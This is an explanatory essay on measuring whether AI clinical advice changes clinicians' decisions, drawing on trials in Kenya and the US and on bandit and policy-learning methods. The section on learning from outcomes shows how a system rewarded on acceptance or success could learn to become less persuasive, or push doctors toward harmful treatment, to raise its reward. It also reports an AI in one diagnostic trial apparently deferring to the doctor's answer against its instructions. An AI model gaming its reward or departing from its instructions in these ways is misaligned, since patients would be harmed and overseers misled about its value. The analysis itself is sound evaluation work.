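AI advice improves a patient's health only if the advice is good, it changes what the clinician does, and that change helps. Many studies check only the advice. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists rated 75% of a Kenyan tool's recommendations as correct, but the study did not assess whether staff followed them. Studies of clinicians using AI advice mostly take place outside real care. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 such studies and found only two in real clinics.

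### Electrocardiograms and weak hearts

A US trial published in 2021 showed that AI advice could change decisions and uncover disease. In *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*, Yao, Rushlow and colleagues tested an algorithm that checks electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for signs of a low ejection fraction. In this condition, the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. Doctors can treat it but often miss it. They confirm it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart.

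Researchers randomized 120 primary care teams, with 358 clinicians and 22,641 patients, according to Medical Xpress' *AI algorithm aids early detection of low ejection fraction* (2021). When the algorithm flagged a patient, clinicians in the intervention group got an email suggesting an echocardiogram. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* adds that they got further emails if they neither ordered the scan nor explained why not. The trial therefore tested the algorithm and the reminders together.

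*Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) reports that clinicians with access to the AI advice newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% for clinicians without it, or about 5 extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients. The two groups ordered similar numbers of echocardiograms, but clinicians with access ordered more of them for flagged patients. A count of scans would not have shown this effect, much as a count of investigations did not show the effect in the Colorado child-protection trial.

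Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar trial among hospital inpatients, reported in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*. The alerts mainly led doctors to consult a cardiologist about high-risk patients, which raised the scans' diagnostic yield without increasing their number. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that neither trial was designed to show whether earlier diagnosis helps patients live longer or stay out of hospital.

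Mayo Clinic announced that, in a later analysis of the primary care trial, "high adopters" of the tool were twice as likely as low adopters to diagnose a low ejection fraction. High adopters were clinicians who ordered the echocardiogram at least 64.3% of the times the tool recommended it, according to Cardiovascular Business. But both groups had the tool, and clinicians who readily order echocardiograms will find more low ejection fractions with or without AI. High adopters also tended to have less experience with complex patients, according to DAIC (2022), so their patients may have differed too. The randomized comparison is a better measure of the effect of having the tool, and it found a smaller increase in diagnoses, of about a third.

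### Red alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. As the officer types notes, a tool called AI Consult checks them with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model much weaker than current ones. The tool shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Officers must acknowledge a red alert but can then leave their plan unchanged.

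In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. It ran silently for the other half, so Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues could see which alerts those officers would have received (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025).

At first, showing the alerts made little difference. About 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. Penda then made the tool faster, coached the officers who had it and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of their visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the group that did not see the alerts. With the tool, 80% of visits therefore ended without a red alert, but 60% would probably have done so even if the alerts had been hidden.

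Independent physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated notes from a random sample of visits. Treatment errors were 4% less common with the tool in the first month and 13% less common after the coaching began. The later figures imply errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. This suggests that the tool had little effect at first because officers were not acting on it, although Penda was also still improving the tool that month.

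The physicians saw only the notes, which were longer in the group with the tool, so part of the improvement may be better record-keeping. Officers also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of their visits in which the tool's first check was red fell from 45% to 35%, with no such fall in the silent group. A record of how officers respond to alerts would miss this benefit, because officers who learn to avoid a mistake no longer trigger the alert.

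Patients did not clearly benefit. When Penda phoned them about a week later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda reached only 39% of patients.

### The randomized follow-up

OpenAI funded that study and took part in the analysis. The Gates Foundation funded the next trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

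Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the tool (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction probably reversed because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the group without it. The adjusted estimate is about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to 1 more.

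The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. By the usual approximation, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 11,000 patients per arm, or 16,500 with the trial's allowance for patients who share an officer. The trial could therefore have missed a modest benefit.

An expert panel in the trial also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Officers followed it fully in only 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. Because officers followed the advice fully or not at all in only 427 cases, at least 289 of the 573 decisions to follow it partly must have been unjustified, and counting partial adherence as success would hide them.

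Panel members also rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in 2,000 visits and preferred those from officers with the tool. But the trial found no difference in specific decisions, such as whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure. Either the improvements were spread across many other conditions, or the officers' notes improved more than their care did.

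Individual patients may still have benefited a great deal. In a Michigan Public (2026) report, Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, describes hearing a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits AI Consult with helping her recognize a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," she says. If she is right, the case was a complier. But if the child had gone home and nobody had discovered the defect within 14 days, the trial would have recorded no treatment failure, so catching it would not have improved the trial's result.

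Higher adherence would not always have been good. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 records from an earlier period at the same clinics. Officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of cases, although the tool's guidance nearly always agreed with local guidelines. Reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. Some officers may have already planned the harmful treatment, so the tool did not necessarily cause all 67 mistakes. But more pressure to follow it could have led to more of them.

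### Before or after the doctor's own opinion

Penda's officers saw the AI's advice as they wrote. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared two other arrangements, in which doctors saw the AI's opinion either before starting a case or only after committing to an answer. Seventy US doctors used a customized version of GPT-4 to diagnose written cases based on real patients.

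| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion after forming their own | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (90% in the paper's abstract) |

The 3-point difference between the two arrangements could easily be due to chance. Doctors in both arrangements scored higher than doctors without AI, but neither group scored higher than the AI alone, so the trial provides no evidence that the doctors improved on the AI's answers.

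The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who saw the AI's opinion second. Their gain of 7 points therefore includes whatever they would have gained from a second look without AI. Their AI may also have given different advice, because they pasted in their own answers along with the case. The transcripts suggested that the AI did not always form its opinion independently, although its instructions required it to. If so, R depends partly on D(0), and some of the agreement between doctor and AI comes from the AI following the doctor. Researchers can prevent this by generating the recommendation before the AI receives the doctor's answer.

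### Bad, ignored or redundant advice

Jain and colleagues found ten studies of AI decision support in primary care published from 2011 to 2025. Their review was too early to include the randomized Penda trial. The effects were mixed. The electrocardiogram algorithm increased diagnoses, but an algorithm that searched health records for signs of dementia did not when clinics used it alone. Only two trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, and neither showed a benefit. In one, 12% of children with asthma had flare-ups with AI support and 15% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the other, physiotherapy patients reported about the same overall improvement with or without the tool, and fewer patients in the AI group had a meaningful gain in physical function (60% compared with 70%).

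Low uptake and weak advice are both possible reasons for such results, but the review could not separate them. Suppose three hospitals each test a system on 1,000 patients for whom it recommends treatment. At the first two, treatment raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points for every patient who would otherwise go without it. At the third, it raises the chance by 10 points for half of such patients and lowers it by 10 points for the other half. At all three, the advice never causes a patient to go without treatment.

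| | Treated, advice hidden | Treated, advice shown | Extra recoveries from showing it | Extra recoveries if doctors always followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant advice | 950 | 960 | 1 | 5 |
| Ignored advice | 500 | 510 | 1 | 50 |
| Bad advice | 500 | 800 | 0 | 0 |

All three trials would find essentially no effect on recovery, but each hospital should respond differently. The first has little to gain from this system, the second should find out why doctors reject good advice, and the third needs a system that gives better advice.

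If doctors often make the recommended choice even when the AI's advice is hidden, much of the advice is redundant. Its influence is the increase in agreement when doctors can see it. Neither measure shows whether the advice is good. To assess that, experts who don't know what the doctor did can judge the cases in which the recommendation conflicts with the doctor's unaided choice. A high rating across all cases is less informative, because the advice may be right mainly where doctors need no help. Randomly preventing doctors from overriding the advice would provide stronger evidence, but this is rarely acceptable in medicine.

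Clinicians can also ignore advice that differs from what they already planned to do, which makes the advice they do follow redundant. Jackson and colleagues cite real deployments in which clinicians rejected advice that conflicted with their first judgement, and patients' outcomes did not change. The physiotherapy trial may have had this problem, since Jain and colleagues report that therapists used the tool little and mainly to reinforce what they already did.

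A hospital should also record whether anyone saw the advice. During the first month of Penda's earlier study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after AI Consult had repeatedly recommended checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the officer saw the alerts, which did not always display at that time. An analyst who counted this case as an override might wrongly attribute a software fault to the officer's judgement.

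Clinicians' compliance with advice varies widely even within one field. Ismail, Sauriasari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease*, reviewed 20 randomized trials of rule-based and AI systems for patients with kidney disease, who often need lower doses of common drugs. Compliance ranged from 17% to 74%. The reasons for low compliance included alert fatigue, lack of time and confusion about how the systems worked. These rates also count redundant advice.

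A 2024 trial by Samal, included in that review, measured a health outcome as well as how often clinicians took the recommended action without the advice. They took it in 49.9% of cases with decision support and 34.6% without. If the advice never put clinicians off an action they would otherwise have taken, it caused about 31% of the matches in the group with support. Patients' systolic blood pressure fell by 14.6 mmHg with support and 11.7 mmHg without. Dividing the extra 2.9 mmHg by the 15.3-percentage-point rise in agreement implies an additional drop of about 19 mmHg per changed decision. That seems large for one change in treatment, so the system may also have improved care in ways that the recorded action missed, or chance may have inflated the result.

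None of the three explanations is sufficient for the randomized Penda trial. Experts approved of most of the advice, and officers followed much of it at least partly. But the trial disabled the tool for the control group, so the adherence figures don't show how many decisions the advice changed, though researchers could still run the tool on the control group's notes. The advice may also have improved decisions without much effect on an outcome that occurred in only 2% of patients.

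### Keeping only the adherent cases

After a null result, researchers may be tempted to analyze only the cases in which people used the system as intended. This is a per-protocol analysis, unlike an intention-to-treat analysis, which includes every case.

Per-protocol analysis reintroduces the selection that randomization removed. In the first hospital example, 66% of patients recover when doctors see the advice and 64% when they don't. If an analyst keeps only the 700 patients whose doctors followed the advice, recovery in that arm rises to 77%, and the apparent effect grows from 2 percentage points to 13. This happens because the analyst has removed the 300 patients with the worst prospects from one arm and left similar patients in the other. Even among compliers, the true effect of following the advice is 10 points.

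In a study of urinary tract infections included in Jain and colleagues' review, treatment success rose from 75% to 80% after practices got an AI tool, and from 75% to 83% among confirmed users. The tool may work better when doctors use it, but doctors who choose to use it may also be more careful in other ways.

In the diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues, excluding six doctors changed whether a result was statistically significant. With all doctors included, those who saw the AI's opinion first took 57 seconds less per case than those who saw it second, which was not a significant difference. The six doctors, all in the group that saw the AI's opinion second, had not followed the instructions exactly, for example by failing to paste in their own answers. Without them, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant.

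If those six doctors completed an average number of cases, they took about 8 minutes per case, while the rest of their group took about 12. Skipping steps saves time, so excluding the doctors who did it made that arrangement look slower. A hospital that introduced the arrangement would probably have some doctors who skip steps too, so Everett and colleagues were right to keep all six in their main analysis.

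Researchers who want to estimate the effect of following the advice can instead use the complier ratio, or adjust for differences between patients if they have patient records as detailed as the Coronary Drug Project's.

An analysis labeled "intention-to-treat" may still exclude some visits. Agweyu and colleagues state in their methods that their intention-to-treat analysis kept visits in which a clinician from the wrong group saw the patient. Elsewhere they report excluding 254 visits from the main analysis for protocol problems, and their patient counts match the exclusion. The excluded visits were split almost evenly (130 with the tool and 124 without), so excluding them is unlikely to have changed the result much.

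### What trial reports leave out

CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the standard checklist for reporting randomized trials, has 14 AI-specific items, which include describing the AI system and how people used it. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) checked 74 reports of medical trials against these items in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*.

| What the checklist asks for | Reports that gave it in full |
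|---|---|
| What the AI's output was | 95% |
| How the output contributed to decisions or care | 51% |
| Access to the system or its code | 42% |
| Analysis of the AI's errors, or a reason for having none | 36% |
| How people handled the input, and what expertise they needed | 34% |
| Which version of the algorithm the trial used | 23% |
| How researchers handled poor or missing input data | 0% |

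The percentages are somewhat harsh, because a report counted only if it covered every question under an item. Some items also fit chatbots badly because they assume that researchers collect the data before the AI receives it, whereas chatbot users write their own input. Still, without the AI's version or an analysis of its errors, readers of a trial that found no effect can't tell whether the advice was bad or whether a newer model would do better.

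All 23 reports on systems for clinicians explained how the AI's output contributed to decisions. But none of the checklist's 14 items specifically covers how often clinicians in the control group took the recommended action without seeing the advice. A report could therefore satisfy the whole checklist without showing how many decisions the AI changed.

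## Learning better recommendations from outcomes people helped to produce

Developers can use the results of past advice to improve a system. If they reward the system whenever someone follows a recommendation and the case ends well, they also give it credit for decisions people would have made anyway, and for good outcomes that were already likely in the cases where people chose to trust it.

In the hospital with 1,000 patients, doctors follow 700 recommendations to treat, and 77% of those patients recover. Showing the recommendations raises the hospital's recovery rate by only 2 percentage points, from 640 patients to 660. A system trained to increase the 77% success rate could do so by becoming less persuasive. If its recommendations changed no decisions, doctors would follow only the 500 that matched their own plans, and 400 of those patients would recover. The success rate of followed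 recommendations would rise to 80%, but 20 fewer patients in the hospital would recover.

Rewarding the number of successes instead of the rate creates a different problem. Suppose treatment lowered the compliers' chance of recovery from 60% to 50%. If the system persuaded their doctors to follow its advice and treat them, 100 of the 200 compliers would recover, adding 100 rewarded cases. But 120 of the 200 would have recovered without treatment, so the system would earn a higher reward even though 20 fewer patients recovered.

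### What each training target teaches

Suppose a hospital can show an AI system's advice for only one of two conditions, and the system always recommends treatment. For the mild condition, doctors treat 95% of patients with or without the advice, and 90% recover whether or not they get treatment. For the serious condition, the advice raises the share of patients treated from 40% to 60%, and treatment raises every patient's chance of recovery from 30% to 50%.

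| Training target | Mild condition | Serious condition | What it teaches the system to recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 95% | 60% | Whatever doctors already do |
| Recovery when doctors accept the advice | 90% | 50% | Actions that doctors accept mainly for patients with good prospects |
| Recovery in all cases where doctors see the advice | 90% | 42% | Anything, as long as the patients were likely to recover |
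| Recovery with advice shown minus recovery with it withheld | 0 points | 4 points | Actions that improve on what doctors would do alone |

Only the last target favours the serious condition, where the advice does some good.

Recovery in all advised cases is a better target when the system is choosing what to recommend for one kind of patient. If the hospital randomly gives doctors advice to treat, advice not to treat or no advice for similar patients, the option with the highest recovery rate also improves recovery the most over no advice. The target is misleading when the patients being compared had different chances of recovery from the start.

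The selective-display policy of Giacchetta and colleagues learns how supporting information affects people's errors, using one model to predict their errors when they see the information and another to predict their errors when they don't. If these predictions are poor, the policy can perform worse than never showing the information, because it may show it in cases where it does harm.

### Code completion

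Some language-model products learn from whether users accept their suggestions. In a September 2025 blog post, the company behind the code editor Cursor described how it trained Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of its reward, the model gets 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets zero for making no suggestion. A suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The company reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

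This reward assigns zero to showing no suggestion instead of measuring what programmers write without one. The post does not describe randomly withholding suggestions to measure this. Acceptance is a more reasonable target here than in medicine, since a programmer who accepts the line she was about to type still saves some typing. But a plausible suggestion with a hidden bug gets the same reward as a correct one. The company could check for this by randomly withholding some suggestions and comparing completion times and bug counts with and without them.

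### Bandits for people who may not comply

A bandit algorithm learns by choosing one action for each new case and recording the result. It must balance trying uncertain actions against repeating the one that has worked best so far. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best action. When people can reject its recommendations, the algorithm also needs a rule for whether to credit the result to the action it recommended or the one the person took.

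Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016), in *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, compare three rules for crediting an outcome to an action. "Chosen" credits the recommended action, "Actual" credits the action the patient took, and "Comply" credits the recommended action only if the patient took it. In their example, rich, healthy patients always take a treatment, while poorer, less healthy patients take it only if the algorithm recommends it. The treatment lowers everyone's wellbeing by 0.25, from 1 to 0.75 for the rich and from 0 to −0.25 for the poor. If half the patients are rich, the average results are as follows.

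| Rule | Credited to treatment | Credited to no treatment | The algorithm learns to recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.25 | 0.375 | No treatment |
| Actual | At least 0.25 | 0 | Treatment |
| Comply | 0.25 | 0 | Treatment |

Only Chosen gets the right answer, because it keeps the rich patients in both averages. It also preserves the usual regret guarantees. But it can learn slowly, because people who ignore the advice make outcomes differ less between recommendations than between treatments. If those people are as healthy as the others, Actual learns faster.

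Nobody knows in advance which rule suits a population, so Della Penna and colleagues combine them in an algorithm called HierarchicalBandit:

1. Set up three bandits that choose treatments, one for each rule, and a fourth that chooses among the three.
2. For each patient, let the fourth bandit pick one of the others, which then picks a treatment to recommend.
3. Record which treatment the patient took and the result.
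4. Credit the result to the bandit that made the recommendation, whether or not the patient followed it.
5. Update the Actual and Comply bandits by their own rules. Update the Chosen bandit only if it made the recommendation.
6. Repeat with the next patient.

Step 4 is the safeguard because the fourth bandit learns to pick the Actual bandit less often if the Actual bandit starts recommending a harmful treatment and its results get worse. In simulations based on a large stroke trial, one version of the algorithm saved 9.2 more lives than choosing treatments at random, while the best method that ignored compliance saved 7.9 more. The advantage was modest but required no extra patients.

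### The best advice may not be the best treatment

Kallus (2017), in *Instrument-Armed Bandits*, shows that "best" can have several meanings when people may not comply. In one example with three treatments, A, B and C, five-eighths of people take whichever one the algorithm recommends. The rest take A if it recommends A or B, and B if it recommends C.

| Treatment | Average result if everyone took it | Average result of recommending it | Average result among people who always comply |
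|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.875 | −0.875 | 1 |
| B | −0.625 | −2.125 | −1 |
| C | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Treatment B is the best to impose on everyone, treatment A is the best for people who comply, and treatment C is the best to recommend. Recommending C works well because the people who don't comply take B, which suits them. Kallus proves that when the best recommendation differs from the best treatment for compliers, no algorithm can keep regret low on both. The conflict disappears when there are only two treatments and nobody does the opposite of what is recommended, because the recommendation then changes the treatment only for compliers.

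Kallus argues that a clinical trial should usually aim to find the best treatment, since more people may comply once the evidence is strong. His algorithms estimate each treatment's effect from how often each recommendation leads to each treatment. They assume that the treatments' relative effects don't depend on how people respond to advice. Doctors with private information would violate this assumption if they followed advice mainly when it helped.

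Della Penna (2026), in *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?*, replies that the target should depend on what an organization plans to use. Suppose each of two treatments is right for half the patients, and the doctor can tell which but the algorithm can't. If the algorithm's message leaves the choice to the doctor, every patient gets the right treatment, while any fixed treatment is right for only half of them. A hospital that will keep letting its doctors decide should therefore learn the value of recommending. A regulator who wants guidance that would hold in other hospitals needs the value of the treatment itself.

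Learning the value of recommending has a drawback, though. In Kallus's example, a system that learns this way recommends C partly because some people will respond by taking B. Della Penna notes that patients may prefer advice they can understand and contest, rather than opaque nudges.

### Policy learning with the recommendation as an instrument

Policy learning uses existing data to choose a rule that assigns an action to each kind of case. *Policy Learning under Endogeneity Using Instrumental Variables* (2022) adapts it to situations in which nobody can mandate the treatment. A government can't easily force people to attend school, for example, but it can encourage them. The method is a way to choose whom to encourage, and it allows for the possibility that people decide about school for reasons the data don't record.

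For patients with a given record x, the gain from recommending treatment is

P(complier | x) × E[τ | complier, x],

assuming exclusion and monotonicity. Suppose one kind of patient gains 20 points from treatment but only 5% are compliers, while another gains 5 points and 60% are compliers. Recommending treatment raises recovery by 1 point in the first case and 3 in the second, so a hospital that can send only a limited number of alerts should use them on patients who benefit less from the treatment.

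*Mind the Gap* (2023) also bases the value of encouragement on responsiveness and the treatment's effect. But it assumes that, among people with the same records and recommendation, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would fare. That assumption is hard to defend when a doctor chooses the treatment after examining the patient.

### Advice that allows for deviations

Many decisions come in sequences, and following only some of the advice can then be worse than following none. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, assume that at each step a person adopts the recommendation with probability θ and otherwise sticks to usual practice:

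actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual practice.

They call θ the adherence level, although usual practice may also match the recommendation.

In their example, the algorithm recommends switching to a new option, perhaps an unfamiliar treatment, and then managing it in a particular way. Someone who makes the switch but falls back on old habits at the next step gets a very bad result. With one choice of the example's settings, usual practice is worth 0.50 and following all the advice is worth 0.55. Following it with probability θ is worth

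0.50 + θ × (θ − 0.95).

At θ = 0.5 this is 0.275, barely half the value of usual practice. The advice helps only if θ is above 0.95. Below that, the algorithm should recommend usual practice.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet find the best advice with value iteration, a standard method for sequential decisions. It starts with a guess at each situation's value, then repeatedly picks the best recommendation and updates the values until they settle. Their version includes the chance of deviation in every update, so the resulting advice avoids situations that would be dangerous if the person stopped following it. In a simulated machine-repair problem, ignoring deviations lost up to 13% of the achievable return, but lost nothing when θ was at least 0.88.

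In this model, θ doesn't affect the best recommendation for one-off decisions. This differs from the earlier example of 100 patients with identical records, where the system should have stayed silent, because Grand-Clément and Pauphilet don't model a doctor who uses private information to decide when to deviate. Their method also needs an estimate of θ. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes algorithms that learn how often people follow advice and can give it only at critical moments.

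### Learning from people's mistakes

McLaughlin and Spiess start from decisions that people made without advice. For each kind of case, their method recommends treatment if the people left untreated would, on average, have gained from it, and recommends against treatment if the people who received it would have done better without it. If both conditions hold, the method picks the recommendation with the larger total gain. If neither holds, it makes no recommendation.

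For the 100 patients with identical records, the method correctly makes no recommendation, because the 80 whom doctors treat benefit from treatment and the 20 whom they leave untreated would be harmed by it. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that their method gives the largest guaranteed improvement under certain assumptions, mainly that people are at least as likely to accept advice that would correct a mistake as advice that would cause one.

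How much advice to give depends on how much the designer trusts people to accept it selectively. McLaughlin and Spiess applied the method to unaided decisions from their hiring game. With a weak assumption about selectivity, it produced only a few safe recommendations, while a strong assumption led to the complementary rule that had worked best in the experiment. They acknowledge that they could not have told from the unaided decisions alone which assumption was right.

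The method also requires knowing what would have happened if people had made the other decision. The hiring game provided both outcomes, but hospital records don't. McLaughlin and Spiess's other approach, which combines the recommendations that worked best in a randomized trial, needs only the outcomes that occurred. But it requires people to respond to a recommendation the same way whatever rule produced it.

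### Old logs and new rules

That requirement may have failed in the hiring game, where the combined rule was not the best one tested. The error can be much larger when a system starts giving more advice. Suppose an alert recommends treatment for 100 patients and changes the doctor's decision for 60 of them, whose chance of recovery each rises by 10 percentage points. That produces 6 extra recoveries. The developer finds 300 more patients who would benefit just as much and expects 24 extra recoveries from alerting on all 400. But if doctors tire of the alerts and change their decision for only 10% of patients, there will be only 4 extra recoveries, fewer than before the expansion, even though every new alert was correct.

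Developers can limit this problem by changing the rule gradually and collecting new data after each change. Cursor's method trains only on responses to the current version of Tab, and the company said it could release a version and gather the next batch of data in about two hours. A hospital might need months to do the same, and its doctors' habits could still be changing by then.

A new rule can also make people more willing to follow advice. *Incentivizing Compliance with Algorithmic Instruments* (2021) models people who at first ignore all recommendations because the planner knows nothing they don't. The planner records the results of the choices they make on their own, then uses that information to make recommendations worth following for some of them. Those recommendations include enough randomness to measure the treatment's effect. Because no one follows the early recommendations, data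 from that period would poorly predict how people respond to the later ones.

### The supervisor who may never find out

More data doesn't always help, because an override can prevent the outcome that would show whether the person or the machine was right. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a doctor who supervises a machine that recommends whether to perform biopsies. The doctor is rational and updates her opinion of the machine whenever she learns whether it was right, but she learns this only if she performs the biopsy.

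Suppose the machine recommends biopsies for 100 patients whom the doctor considers healthy, and 30 of them have cancer. If she overrides it each time, her records will not show that she missed those 30 cancers, at least until symptoms appear. Suppose she also performs 100 biopsies that the machine advised against and finds 5 cancers. Her records will show that the machine was wrong about those 5 patients and right about the other 95, but not that it can find cancers she misses. A new model trained on her biopsy results would have no data from the 100 patients she did not biopsy.

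As Grand-Clément and Pauphilet summarize the result, in some situations the doctor never learns how good the machine is and keeps overruling it some of the time, indefinitely. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* points out that frequent overrides therefore need not come from a dislike of algorithms. The doctor chooses what seems best for each patient and has no reason to perform a biopsy she thinks unnecessary just to test the machine.

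Comparing cases where the advice was shown with cases where it was withheld avoids this problem if the hospital records every patient's outcome, as it can with recovery. This comparison is not enough when the decision determines whether there is an outcome to record. The software company solved this by acting on a random share of the algorithm's recommendations, which meant interviewing some applicants its screeners would have rejected. In close cases, a hospital could similarly offer a follow-up scan to a random share of patients whose doctors overruled advice to perform a biopsy.
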